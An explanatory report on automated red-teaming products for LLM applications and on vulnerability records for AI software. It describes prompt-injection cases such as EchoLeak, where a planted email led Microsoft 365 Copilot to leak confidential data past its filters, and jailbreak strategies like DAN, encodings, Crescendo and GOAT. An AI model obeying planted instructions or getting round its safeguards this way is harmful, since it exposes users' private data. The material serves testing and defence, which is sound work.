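# Automated red-teaming products for LLM applications and vulnerability records for AI software

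## LLM applications, their flaws and the records kept of them

An LLM application is a product built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a text one fragment, or token, at a time. Besides the model, the product includes the developer's written instructions, the documents and databases it draws on, the tools it can operate and the ordinary code that connects them. Any of these parts can contain a security flaw. Companies that build these applications can buy automated red-teaming software, which attacks the application and scores the results. They can also subscribe to databases of known flaws in AI and machine-learning software. Most such databases organise their entries around CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers, a public numbering system for software vulnerabilities that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation,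 started in 1999.

### How an LLM application works

When a customer asks a shop's support assistant about a late parcel, for example, the application's code searches the shop's help pages and the customer's past emails for relevant passages, a step called retrieval. The code then combines four things into a single prompt: the system prompt, in which the developer has set out the assistant's role and limits; the retrieved passages; a description of the available tools, such as those for looking up orders and sending emails; and the customer's question. The model returns text. If the text contains a tool request, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces an answer for the customer. Much of this code usually comes from open-source frameworks and libraries, and the model may run on another company's servers.

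The damage an attack can do depends largely on the tools the model can use. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) contrasts a model that only produces text, where a failure means harmful or false text, with an application that gives the model access to files, email or databases, where a failure can change something outside the conversation. The same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an assistant that can write to a database.

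### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the application. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes an attacker telling a support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data and send emails. In the indirect form, the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, so the attacker needs no access to the application. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in their CV that tells the recruiter's screening software to approve them for an interview.

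That last example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the problem is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, text typed into a form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, since it receives the system prompt, the retrieved email and the customer's question as one run of tokens and predicts the next token from the whole. Training and filters can lower the chance that the model follows instructions from the wrong part, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the risk.

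A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce output its developer meant it to withhold. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) mentions the "DAN" prompt, which used role-play to get past ChatGPT's content filters. Jailbreaking overlaps with prompt injection, and writers often confuse the two terms. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as one possible goal of prompt injection, which can also aim to steal data or misuse tools. They add that a jailbreak that produces only forbidden text in a plain chatbot can become a command to read, write or send in a connected one.

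Practitioners regard prompt injection as the most serious of these risks. OWASP (2026) kept it first in the August 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that fairly few recorded incidents involve it so far. The ranking therefore reflects expert judgment about what could happen at least as much as recorded incidents.

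### Three kinds of flaw

Attack names don't reliably show who has to repair a flaw, because different researchers use the same names for different things. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore sorts its 13 types of vulnerability by the part of the system in which they arise, so that the people responsible for each part can see which flaws are theirs. Three broader categories are enough here. A component flaw is a defect in a library, framework or server that developers use to build or run AI systems. An application flaw is a defect in how one product connects a model to data, tools or users. A model behaviour flaw is an unwanted response that comes from the trained model itself, with no faulty line of code to patch.

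PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running neural networks, had a serious component flaw that became public in April 2025. Developers save a trained model as a file and load it later with a PyTorch function. Some model file formats can carry code as well as numbers, so a file from a stranger may run commands on the machine that opens it. PyTorch's documentation described its restricted loading mode as safe, but Ji'an Zhou found that a file loaded this way could still run an attacker's code. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) entry lists releases 1.0.0 to 2.5.1 as affected and 2.6.0 as the first fixed release. OSV, another open database, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in its own *PyTorch* (2025) entry.

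The maintainers of PyTorch were able to fix this flaw for all users by releasing a new version. A company can check whether it has the flaw by comparing its installed version with the list, and a program can do this automatically. Such checks matter because flaws in libraries and agent frameworks spread through PyPI and npm, the public registries from which developers download packages, as *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes. A match shows only that the faulty version is present. The risk is much lower for a company that loads only its own model files than for one that downloads them from strangers.

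EchoLeak, the subject of Reddy and Gujral's case study, was an application flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's emails and files. An outside attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions that looked like normal business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the retrieval step placed the email in the prompt beside internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had installed several safeguards, including a filter for injected instructions, but the attack got past them all.

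Researchers at Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May and published the CVE record on 11 June, stating that it had no evidence of real attacks. Only Microsoft could make the fix, and customers had nothing to install. The record, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), has a tag marking the product as available only as a hosted service and a dash in place of the version number, so customers had no version to look up. A second record with the same title, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), covers a later Copilot flaw. In it, Microsoft states that it has already dealt with the problem, that users need take no action and that it published the record for transparency.

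Application flaws do have a version number when customers install the product themselves. In November 2026, a CVE record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source project, described a prompt-injection flaw in releases up to 2.52.0 and advised users to upgrade to 2.53.0. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which bind the organisations that assign CVE identifiers, advise against assigning one to a flaw in a product that was never publicly available, which would include an application that a company builds only for its own staff. If the shop in the example had built its assistant purely for internal use, the shop alone would be responsible for finding and repairing a flaw in how the assistant handled emails, and there would normally be no public record of it.

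Suppose a customer uses a role-play to get the shop's assistant to write something the model's developer had trained it to refuse. This is a model behaviour flaw, and the developer and the shop share responsibility for it. The developer can train the model further, and the shop can filter the answers and restrict the tools, but neither measure is a fix like PyTorch 2.6.0. A new version of the model doesn't guarantee that the flaw has gone, since another wording may still work. David C makes the same point about filters that block known phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Another organisation that uses the model can try the prompt on its own application, but one harmless reply proves little, because its system prompt and filters will differ from the shop's and a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions.

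NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a jailbroken model is working normally, because it applies its parameters as trained. The paper would assign any CVE identifier to the application that failed to detect or limit the hostile input, since an identifier for the model would only repeat that all such models are open to this kind of attack. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, a model deliberately corrupted during training, because the fault is in a particular file that users can identify. Others disagree about where CVEs belong, and the CVE Program's rules forbid the assigning organisations to decide a case solely because the technology is AI.

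### Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and techniques

A vulnerability is one flaw in one product. The CVE Program defines it as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A weakness is a type of flaw. MITRE began cataloguing weaknesses seven years after CVE to name the root causes of individual vulnerabilities, which led to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). An attack technique is a method that may work on many products. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* uses the term "attack pattern" for the common approach to exploiting a weakness. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its catalogue of attack patterns says the descriptions come from close analysis of real exploits, so a catalogue of techniques also records what attackers have already done.

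EchoLeak illustrates all three terms. The vulnerability is CVE-2025-32711, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft listed its weakness as CWE-74, a broad category covering many kinds of injection. The technique is an indirect prompt injection that gets private data out through a web address. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen other products.

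This difference affects how CVE identifiers are assigned. If several products are vulnerable because they share the same faulty code, the CVE Program requires a single identifier for all of them; if they do not share the code, each should have its own. One identifier therefore covers the PyTorch flaw in every product that uses the library. An injection technique gets no identifier itself, but a dozen assistants that are vulnerable to it through their own separate code should have a dozen identifiers, provided that someone finds and reports each case.

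A weakness type can link flaws in unrelated products, but anyone who searches by the prompt injection type alone will miss some of the best-known cases. That type is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, and in November 2026 a public index showed 29 CVE records that cite it. The EchoLeak record cites CWE-74 instead, and the 2026 Copilot record cites CWE-77. According to the CWE-1427 entry, an indirect injection or a jailbreak may have a different weakness as its root cause.

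### What a red-teaming tool and a vulnerability feed provide

An automated red-teaming tool sends attacks to a running application, and its evaluator judges from the responses whether they worked. The evaluator may apply fixed rules or use another model. The tool usually reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the evaluator labels successful. These results give the defender evidence about its own product, with its own system prompt, documents and tools. The tool can expose a flaw for which no record exists, such as a support assistant that follows instructions in a customer's email, but only if it can generate an attack that triggers the flaw. CWE-1427 advises starting with known injection techniques and then adapting them to the system under test.

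A vulnerability feed is a machine-readable stream of records. The PyTorch entry in the GitHub Advisory Database contains the CVE identifier, the package name and registry, the affected versions, the first repaired version, the weakness type, a severity score and links to further information. A scanner compares these fields with a list of the software a company has installed. It can check thousands of components at once without attacking anything, and a match shows which version to install. A scanner can't use the feed to check how the shop's developers connected the email archive to the model, because that arrangement exists nowhere else and has no package name to match.

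### Old records and new attacks

A CVE record describes a flaw that somebody has already found, so its usefulness against a new method of attack depends partly on how new the method is. An attacker may only reword a familiar injection, or may apply a familiar technique to a product on which nobody has tried it, which is roughly what happened with EchoLeak if Willison is right. A technique without precedent is rarer and harder to prepare for.

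A record is useful to users of the affected product if it reaches them before attackers exploit the flaw and there is still something they can do. It is useful to everyone else only if somebody works out the technique and turns it into a test for other applications, and the record may not contain enough detail for that. The one-sentence description of EchoLeak attributes the leak to "AI command injection" but omits how the instructions reached the model and how the data left. A tester therefore has to follow the link to Aim Security's own account, which appeared in June 2025, about five months after the discovery. A test based on that account would show how an application responds to attacks that resemble EchoLeak, but it is not yet clear how much the result would reveal about other attacks.

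## What automated red-teaming products do

Microsoft set up a team in 2018 to attack its own AI systems, and in January 2025 the team described that work in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Much of the testing was manual, but there were too many products and possible attacks to try everything by hand, so the team built PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), an open-source library for producing, disguising and scoring attacks in large numbers. Microsoft has since made PyRIT the core of the AI Red Teaming Agent, a product for customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Promptfoo, an open-source program with a paid version for large companies, does similar work on almost any platform.

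A run works in much the same way in both products. Suppose the target is the shop's support assistant from the previous section, and the shop wants to know whether a logged-in customer can get it to reveal another customer's address and phone number.

### Describing the target

The tool first needs a way to reach the application. Promptfoo's *Architecture* mentions more than 30 types of target, including a web address that accepts requests, a script that the customer writes and an automated browser that types into the chat window. The choice of target affects what the run can find, because an attack sent straight to the model bypasses the retrieval step, tools and filters that the application would apply to an attack typed into the chat window.

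The tool also needs a written description of what the application is for. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* includes an example description of a healthcare assistant, covering its features, the records it can and can't reach, its types of user and the format of its patient numbers. The shop would write that its assistant helps customers with their own orders, can look up orders and send emails, and must never give one customer's details to another. It could add a separate description for staff, who may see orders that a customer may not. Promptfoo uses the description to write the attacks and to judge the replies, so anything the shop leaves out weakens both.

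Microsoft's product does some of this drafting itself. To test for forbidden actions, it starts from a template that sorts actions into those an agent must never take, those that need a person's approval (such as financial transactions) and those that can't be undone (such as deleting files). A person must confirm or edit this list before the run (Microsoft, 2025). *New Features* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a profiling step for agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The step discovers an agent's goals and tools, then selects attacks to suit them. Profiling can reveal that the shop's assistant is able to look up any order, but it can reveal which orders the shop wants kept private only if somebody has written that down.

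### Generating the attacks

Promptfoo divides this work among plugins, each of which produces malicious inputs for one type of vulnerability. Some plugins take their prompts from published research datasets. Others use a language model, called the attacker model, to write new prompts that fit the description of the application. The default is five tests per plugin.

The plugin most relevant to the shop tests for unauthorised access to data and might generate requests for other people's order details. The shop could also write its own rule as a custom policy, and Promptfoo would generate tests for that rule alone. One of Promptfoo's sample policies forbids disclosing another customer's order, ticket or profile data.

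The quality of the attacks depends heavily on the attacker model. By default, Promptfoo generates the attacks on a remote service that it runs. A company can generate them on its own machines instead, but Promptfoo warns that the results are generally poor with most models. It also warns that some model providers, including Anthropic, may disable the accounts of customers who use their models to write harmful test cases.

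The AI Red Teaming Agent starts from a curated set of seed prompts for each category of risk, such as violent content or self-harm. To test for forbidden actions, it generates requests from the customer's policies and the descriptions of the tested agent's tools. To test for leaks of sensitive data, Microsoft uses invented records and mock tools that imitate services such as a search index or a database. If the shop had built its assistant in Foundry, the run would test whether the assistant gives away invented customer details, but not the permissions on the shop's real order database.

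### Disguising and delivering them

LLM applications often refuse a direct request for a stranger's phone number, so the tools rewrite each request in several ways. Promptfoo calls these rewriting methods "strategies".

The simplest strategies apply a fixed transformation to the request, such as encoding it in Base64 or Morse code, replacing letters with lookalikes, or wrapping it in a well-known jailbreak like DAN. In Microsoft's example, a model refuses to say how to loot a bank when asked directly but answers when the characters in the question are reversed. Fixed transformations take little compute and produce the same text every time. However, according to Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies*, they are easy to detect, and model developers have often trained their models to resist them.

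In more expensive strategies, the attacker model reads each refusal, rewrites the request and tries again until the evaluator reports a success or the budget runs out. In the shop's case, the attacker model might pose as a courier who can't find the house, then switch to another role if the assistant refuses.

Multi-turn strategies spread the attack over a conversation. Crescendo, which Promptfoo adapted from Microsoft research, starts with a harmless message and escalates in small steps. A run against the shop might first ask about the customer's own late parcel, then about how the shop handles parcels left at the wrong door, and finally about the neighbour's order. If the assistant refuses, the tool returns to an earlier point in the conversation and tries a different continuation. The sample settings in Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy* allow Crescendo five turns and five returns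 to an earlier point. They allow ten turns for Hydra, which also reuses tactics that have worked elsewhere in the same scan.

Promptfoo estimates that most encodings raise the attack success rate by 20–30%, several strategies that refine a single message by 60–80%, and most multi-turn strategies by 70–90%. These are the vendor's round figures for its own product. They are useful for deciding roughly which strategies to try first, but not for predicting the result for a particular assistant.

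The number of tests grows quickly. Five requests and three strategies make 15 disguised tests, or 20 with the five originals. A multi-turn test may need ten or more calls to a model. Promptfoo therefore advises customers to use multi-turn strategies on a smaller selection of tests.

### Attacks that arrive in documents and tool results

To test for an indirect prompt injection such as EchoLeak, the tool has to plant the attack in an email or document instead of sending it through the chat window, as in every attack on the shop's assistant so far. Microsoft's product pairs an ordinary user question with a simulated email or document that contains a placeholder. During the run, the product replaces the placeholder with an attack, a mock tool returns the altered email or document, and the evaluator checks whether the agent followed the planted instructions. In the shop's version, an innocent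 customer would ask about a late parcel, and the simulated email archive would return a message with instructions to reveal someone else's address.

Promptfoo has plugins for poisoned documents and for agents that keep a memory between conversations. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* describes the memory test, in which the tool gives the agent some facts to remember, sends a message meant to corrupt them, and then asks a question that depends on the original facts. The guide also explains how to test one step of an agent on its own. If the shop's assistant revealed an address, a test of the tool-selection step could show whether the model had asked for the wrong order. If it had, the developers would still need to find out why the lookup code returned that order.

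Tests of this kind can do damage, because an assistant that can send emails may send real ones during a test. Microsoft recommends testing in a non-production environment with resources like those in production. Microsoft's mock tools return invented data but can't yet imitate the consequences of an action. If a company scans a live system, its security staff may mistake the scan for a real attack. Palo Alto Networks adds an identifying header to every request so staff can filter the scan out of their logs.

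### Judging the replies

Promptfoo's evaluator, which it calls a grader, is another language model, GPT-5 by default. According to Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives*, the grader compares the reply with the description of the application and gives a verdict of pass or fail, a score from 0 to 1 and a reason. A pass means the application behaved as intended, so a successful attack appears as a fail.

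The shop's assistant passes if it refuses to give the phone number and fails if it gives a real customer's number. It is harder to grade a made-up number that belongs to nobody. Microsoft looks for leaks by matching the format of sensitive data, and it counts a match whether the data is real or invented. A grader model might pass or fail the made-up number, depending on the shop's instructions. The shop can supply sample replies with the correct verdict and a reason, or written guidance that overrides the default criteria. According to Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming*, the main cause of false flags is a vague description of the application.

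With agents, the evaluator also has to check actions, because an assistant might refuse in the chat after it has already emailed the details to the attacker. Microsoft's product therefore checks the results of tool calls as well as the text when it tests for forbidden actions.

### Reporting and running again

The AI Red Teaming Agent produces a scorecard that breaks down the attack success rate by risk category and attack technique. The rate depends on which attacks the tester included. For example, *Reading the report*, from the open-source agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, shows sample results for two attack strategies, Crescendo and GOAT, each used on three test cases. Four of the six attacks succeed, a rate of 66.7%. Crescendo succeeds in one case and GOAT in all three, so the same agent would have scored 33.3% with Crescendo alone and 100% with GOAT alone.

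Promptfoo's report lists each vulnerability's type and severity, the attack that exposed it and steps to reduce the risk. It can also group the findings by outside frameworks, including the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. The plugin sets the severity level, which the customer can change, so the level reflects a judgment about a whole class of failure. Since September 2025, according to Promptfoo's *Release Notes*, reports have also included a risk score from 0 to 10. CVSS, the system for scoring published vulnerabilities, uses the same range, but the two scores aren't comparable because Promptfoo's overall score describes one company's application rather than one flaw in a product that many companies may use.

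Suppose one of the Crescendo conversations got the neighbour's phone number. The shop's developers change the order lookup so that ordinary code checks who is logged in before returning a record. Promptfoo recommends fixed permission checks like this, which don't depend on the model's judgment. The developers then run the tests again. Promptfoo's retry strategy automatically adds earlier failures to the new run, and the shop can set the tests to run whenever a developer changes the code. Microsoft recommends testing again when a company changes its application's model, and scheduling further runs after release.

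The second result could be better even if the fix didn't work, because the attacker model may have written weaker attacks or the assistant's replies may have varied. Strands Agents' *Red teaming* advises developers to treat a clean run as evidence, not a guarantee. In the shop's case, the check in the lookup code is stronger evidence than the test result, because a developer can read the code and see that the check applies to every request.

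### How the products compare

The comparison also includes garak and OpenAI Red Teaming. NVIDIA maintains garak, an open-source scanner that sends large sets of mostly fixed prompts and checks the replies with detectors, many of which are simple rules or small classifiers. OpenAI Red Teaming is a managed service for enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Red teaming* points other developers to Promptfoo and gives no details of the service's attacks or evaluator. A dash in the table means that the information is missing from OpenAI's page or Palo Alto Networks' April 2026 notes.

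| Product | Attacks | Turns | Tools and retrieved data | Evaluator | Continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Fixed and generated | Single and multi-turn | Tests whole agents or single steps; plants text in documents and memory | Language model, with customer's examples | Runs after code changes; repeats earlier failures |
| Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent | Fixed seed prompts and generated requests | Both, but single-turn for data leaks and forbidden actions | Mock tools with invented data; Foundry agents only | Language models and pattern matching | Runs after code changes or on a schedule |
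| Strands Agents | Fixed scripts and generated | Multi-turn | Developer connects the agent | Language model | Developer keeps successful attacks as tests |
| garak | Mostly fixed | Mostly single | Places hidden instructions in text within the prompt | Mostly rules and classifiers | Developer can script it |
| OpenAI Red Teaming | – | – | Accepts applications and agents | – | – |
| Palo Alto Networks | Tailored to the agent's profile | – | Discovers a Copilot Studio agent's tools | – | – |

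Language coverage also varies. Microsoft's preview, as documented in December 2025, tested for data leaks and forbidden actions only in English. Palo Alto Networks added six other languages in April 2026, since a model may refuse a request in English but comply with it in German. Promptfoo can generate tests in many languages and recommends including some with little training data, such as Bengali or Swahili, because models often have weaker defenses in them.

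All of this comes from the vendors' own documentation, which describes what a tool attempts but not how many of an application's flaws it finds or how often its verdicts are right. A long list of plugins is therefore weak evidence of quality, and a product with little public documentation could be better or worse than the others.

### Who owns the tools

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms. RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026) put Promptfoo's value at about $85.5 million after its 2025 funding round. The purchase was subject to the usual closing conditions and appears to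 have closed by 17 April, when the project's GitHub page stated that Promptfoo "is now part of OpenAI" and remained open source.

Published figures for Promptfoo's customers differ widely. OpenAI put them at over 25% of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, gave the same share in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* and wrote that "teams at" those companies rely on the tool. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* gives "30-plus", which Promptfoo released with its July 2025 funding round as the number of companies running its paid platform in production. Both figures could be correct, since the larger one is eight months newer and may include companies where a single team uses the free version. All of the figures come from Promptfoo or its buyer, OpenAI.

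The purchase may also make Promptfoo less independent, because companies use it to compare OpenAI's models with those of competing developers. Its default grader is also an OpenAI model. Webster and D'Angelo have promised to keep supporting a wide range of models, and anyone can inspect the open-source code or choose another grader. The remote service that generates many of the attacks is harder for outsiders to check.

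### How a new attack becomes a test

The GOAT strategy in the Strands Agents report comes from *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, an October 2024 paper by researchers at Meta. In their system, an attacker model holds an ordinary-sounding conversation with the target and combines seven known techniques as it goes. Promptfoo (2024) announced its own GOAT strategy on 5 November. Sauter explains in *Introducing GOAT* that the attacker model examines the target's last reply, considers whether it is getting closer to its goal and chooses one or more techniques for the next message.

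Promptfoo's staff wrote their own version of GOAT and described it as inspired by Meta's research. Their test may therefore differ from the attack in the paper, and a company that passes it may not resist the published attack. The same applies to Crescendo and other strategies that vendors have adapted from research.

Vendors can respond faster when their product already has most of the necessary parts. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a spying campaign. Four days later, Promptfoo published a guide to replicating the attack with its tool. Promptfoo also adds larger features regularly. Its release notes list a strategy that plans attacks with several AI agents in October 2025, Hydra in November and tests for false source citations in January 2026. The notes don't record when each idea first appeared elsewhere, so they can't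 show how long Promptfoo usually takes to add one. The vendor chose to publicise the two cases with known dates, and they don't show how many published attacks never became tests.

Customers can also add their own attacks. Promptfoo accepts new strategies as code or written instructions, and one of its plugins uses a public collection of jailbreak prompts on GitHub. In December 2025, CalypsoAI announced custom attacks for its red-teaming product in its *Release notes* (2025). A shop that reads about a new attack on support assistants could therefore test for it the same day, if someone there understands the attack well enough to describe it.

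How a customer gets updates depends on where the attack runs. Fixed transformations are part of the program, so the customer gets new ones by installing a new version. Many of Promptfoo's adaptive strategies rely on its remote service, even in the free edition, so the vendor could improve them without the customer installing anything. That would make results from different months harder to compare.

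### What people still have to do

Someone at the shop has to work out who might attack the system and what they would want from it, which is called threat modelling. Promptfoo's default plugins cover many general failures, from hate speech to stolen system prompts, and the company advises customers to remove the plugins that don't matter for their application. The shop can't learn from this list that a violent former partner might use the assistant to find a customer's new address. That risk would justify many more tests of address requests than the default five.

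The results of threat modelling go into the custom policies. Promptfoo recommends writing one rule per policy and specifying the protected data or action and any exceptions. "Protect customer privacy" would be too vague, since the grader would have no way to tell whether a customer may ask about a gift they sent to someone else. If the shop allows that, the policy has to include the exception, or the report will count correct replies as failures.

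Some risks also lie outside the chat interface that these tools test. In one case from its 2025 account, Microsoft's red team found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used media library, in a video-processing application. The old version had a flaw that could let an attacker make the application's server send requests to internal systems. A tool that matches installed software to CVE records is better suited to finding an ordinary component flaw like this than a simulated conversation is.

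Somebody then has to confirm the findings. Microsoft warns that false positives are always possible because language models judge the results, and it recommends reviewing them before acting. For the shop, this means checking whether the phone number in the transcript belongs to a real customer and whether the tester's account had permission to see it. Other findings need an expert to review them. Microsoft's red team found that language models could recognise hate speech fairly well but were less reliable judges of content in medicine or cybersecurity.

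Fixing the flaw is also the company's job. Since October 2025, Promptfoo has offered remediation reports with suggested system prompt changes and filters. Adding a line to the system prompt is the quickest of these fixes, but a reworded attack may get past it. Adding the identity check to the order lookup takes more work, and the shop's developers have to know their code well enough to see that the check belongs there.

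## How reliable the tools' verdicts are

The attack success rate (ASR) in a red-teaming report depends on both the application and the evaluator. The rate is too high if the evaluator mistakes refusals for breaches, and too low if it misses real breaches. Researchers have measured these errors in several open-source tools, and some of the errors are large enough to change which of two models looks safer.

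### How evaluator errors change the rate

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the rate as a function of the evaluator, E:

ASR(E) = [E(x₁, y₁) + E(x₂, y₂) + … + E(x_N, y_N)] / N

N is the number of attacks, x is an attack prompt and y is the reply to it. E equals 1 if the evaluator labels the attack successful and 0 if it doesn't. The formula includes no separate check of whether the attack worked, so two evaluators can produce different rates from the same replies.

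Suppose a tool sends 2,000 attacks to the shop's assistant, and 100 of them (5%) obtain another customer's details. The evaluator correctly flags 90% of successful attacks (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 85% of failed ones (its specificity). It therefore flags 90 of the 100 successes, but also 285 of the 1,900 failures. The tool reports 375 successes, or 18.75%, which is almost four times the true rate. Only 24% of the flagged attacks worked, so developers who review them will mostly see false alarms.

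The errors can also hide progress. If the shop fixes the flaw completely, the true rate falls to zero, but the evaluator still flags 15% of the attacks. The measured rate drops from 18.75% to 15%, which looks like a minor improvement.

This evaluator overstates the attack success rate when fewer than 60% of attacks succeed and understates it when more do. That threshold depends on how often the evaluator makes each kind of error. An evaluator that wrongly flagged 2% of failed attacks as successful but missed 18% of successful ones would understate the rate whenever more than 10% of attacks succeeded. If half of the attacks succeeded, it would report a rate of 42%.

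### Correcting the rate

If the shop knows its evaluator's error rates, it can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this gives (0.1875 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 0.05, which is the true 5%.

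In practice the shop has to estimate the error rates by labelling some replies by hand. Suppose its staff label 100 successful attacks and 100 failed ones and find the same 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues propose would run from 0 to about 13%. The shop could conclude that 18.75% was too high, but could not tell whether the assistant was leaking data at all. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because most of the attacks failed, so the shop would do better to label more failures and fewer successes. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten of each, and using it to calculate the best split for the rest.

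The correction works badly with a weak evaluator. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. For an evaluator that guesses at random, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. The paper also says that reusing error rates measured on one model to correct the results for another assumes that the evaluator behaves the same way on both. This assumption matters to a shop that has just changed the model behind its assistant.

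### The test of garak

In March 2026, Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe published the most detailed test of a scanner's evaluators. They used version 0.13.2 of garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner, and ran 25 of its attack categories against Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They scanned each model three times, sending up to 100 prompts per category in each run, and collected about 23,000 replies. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero.

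Two evaluators then judged the same replies. One was garak's default set, 82% of which are fixed rules such as searches for particular words. The other was Grok-4.1, a language model given a general description of a successful attack. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading.

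Disagreement alone doesn't show which evaluator is wrong. The team therefore had a third model, GPT-5.2, evaluate the replies in the 22 disputed categories without access to the earlier verdicts, and used its verdicts as the reference. Garak's default evaluators matched the reference 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 did so 89% of the time. The table gives results for seven of the categories.

| Attack category | Garak's default evaluators | Grok-4.1 |
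|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen (requests for malware) | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| All 22 disputed categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The default evaluators did better in four categories: ANSI Escape, AV Spam Scanning, Leak Replay and TAP. The difference in ANSI Escape is too small to mean much. In AV Spam Scanning, the attacker wants the model to output particular strings. A rule can check for those exactly, which may be why the default did so well. Neither evaluator did well on Topic. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both score poorly, the attack's definition of success may be too vague, and the scanner's developers may need to rewrite or remove it.

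Using Grok-4.1 for all 22 categories added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost a little under $15, but most of the improvement cost much less. Replacing the default evaluators with Grok-4.1 in the few categories with the most to gain raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for 15 cents, and replacing a further group raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 categories replaced, then fell slightly as Grok-4.1 replaced rules that had been more accurate.

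These accuracy figures depend on how reliable GPT-5.2's reference verdicts are. Those verdicts matched human labels on 93% of 200 replies, but the only annotator was the paper's first author. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 are also both language models, so they may make some of the same mistakes, which would inflate Grok-4.1's accuracy. Even in the worst case, with GPT-5.2 wrong on 7% of replies and every error favouring Grok-4.1, the gap between the two evaluators would still be about three points, down from 17. The 72% figure excludes the three categories in which the evaluators largely agreed, so garak's overall accuracy was probably somewhat higher.

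### Earlier and independent tests

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) found similar problems in an earlier Fujitsu study, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*. They ran four scanners (garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and Giskard, made by the French company of the same name) against four models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. Garak's evaluators did worst, misclassifying up to 37% of attacks. PyRIT and Giskard, which made more use of language models to judge replies, were the most reliable.

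Some of the mistakes were simple. One of Giskard's rules treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it cleared a reply in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. A garak rule searched for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a reply that left out the colon. Language models used as evaluators also made mistakes. In one PyRIT attack, the prompt asked for two answers, and the target refused in one and complied in the other. The evaluator identified the harmful answer but ruled that the attack had failed, because its instructions seemed to count any refusal as a failure. All four tools have changed since 2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

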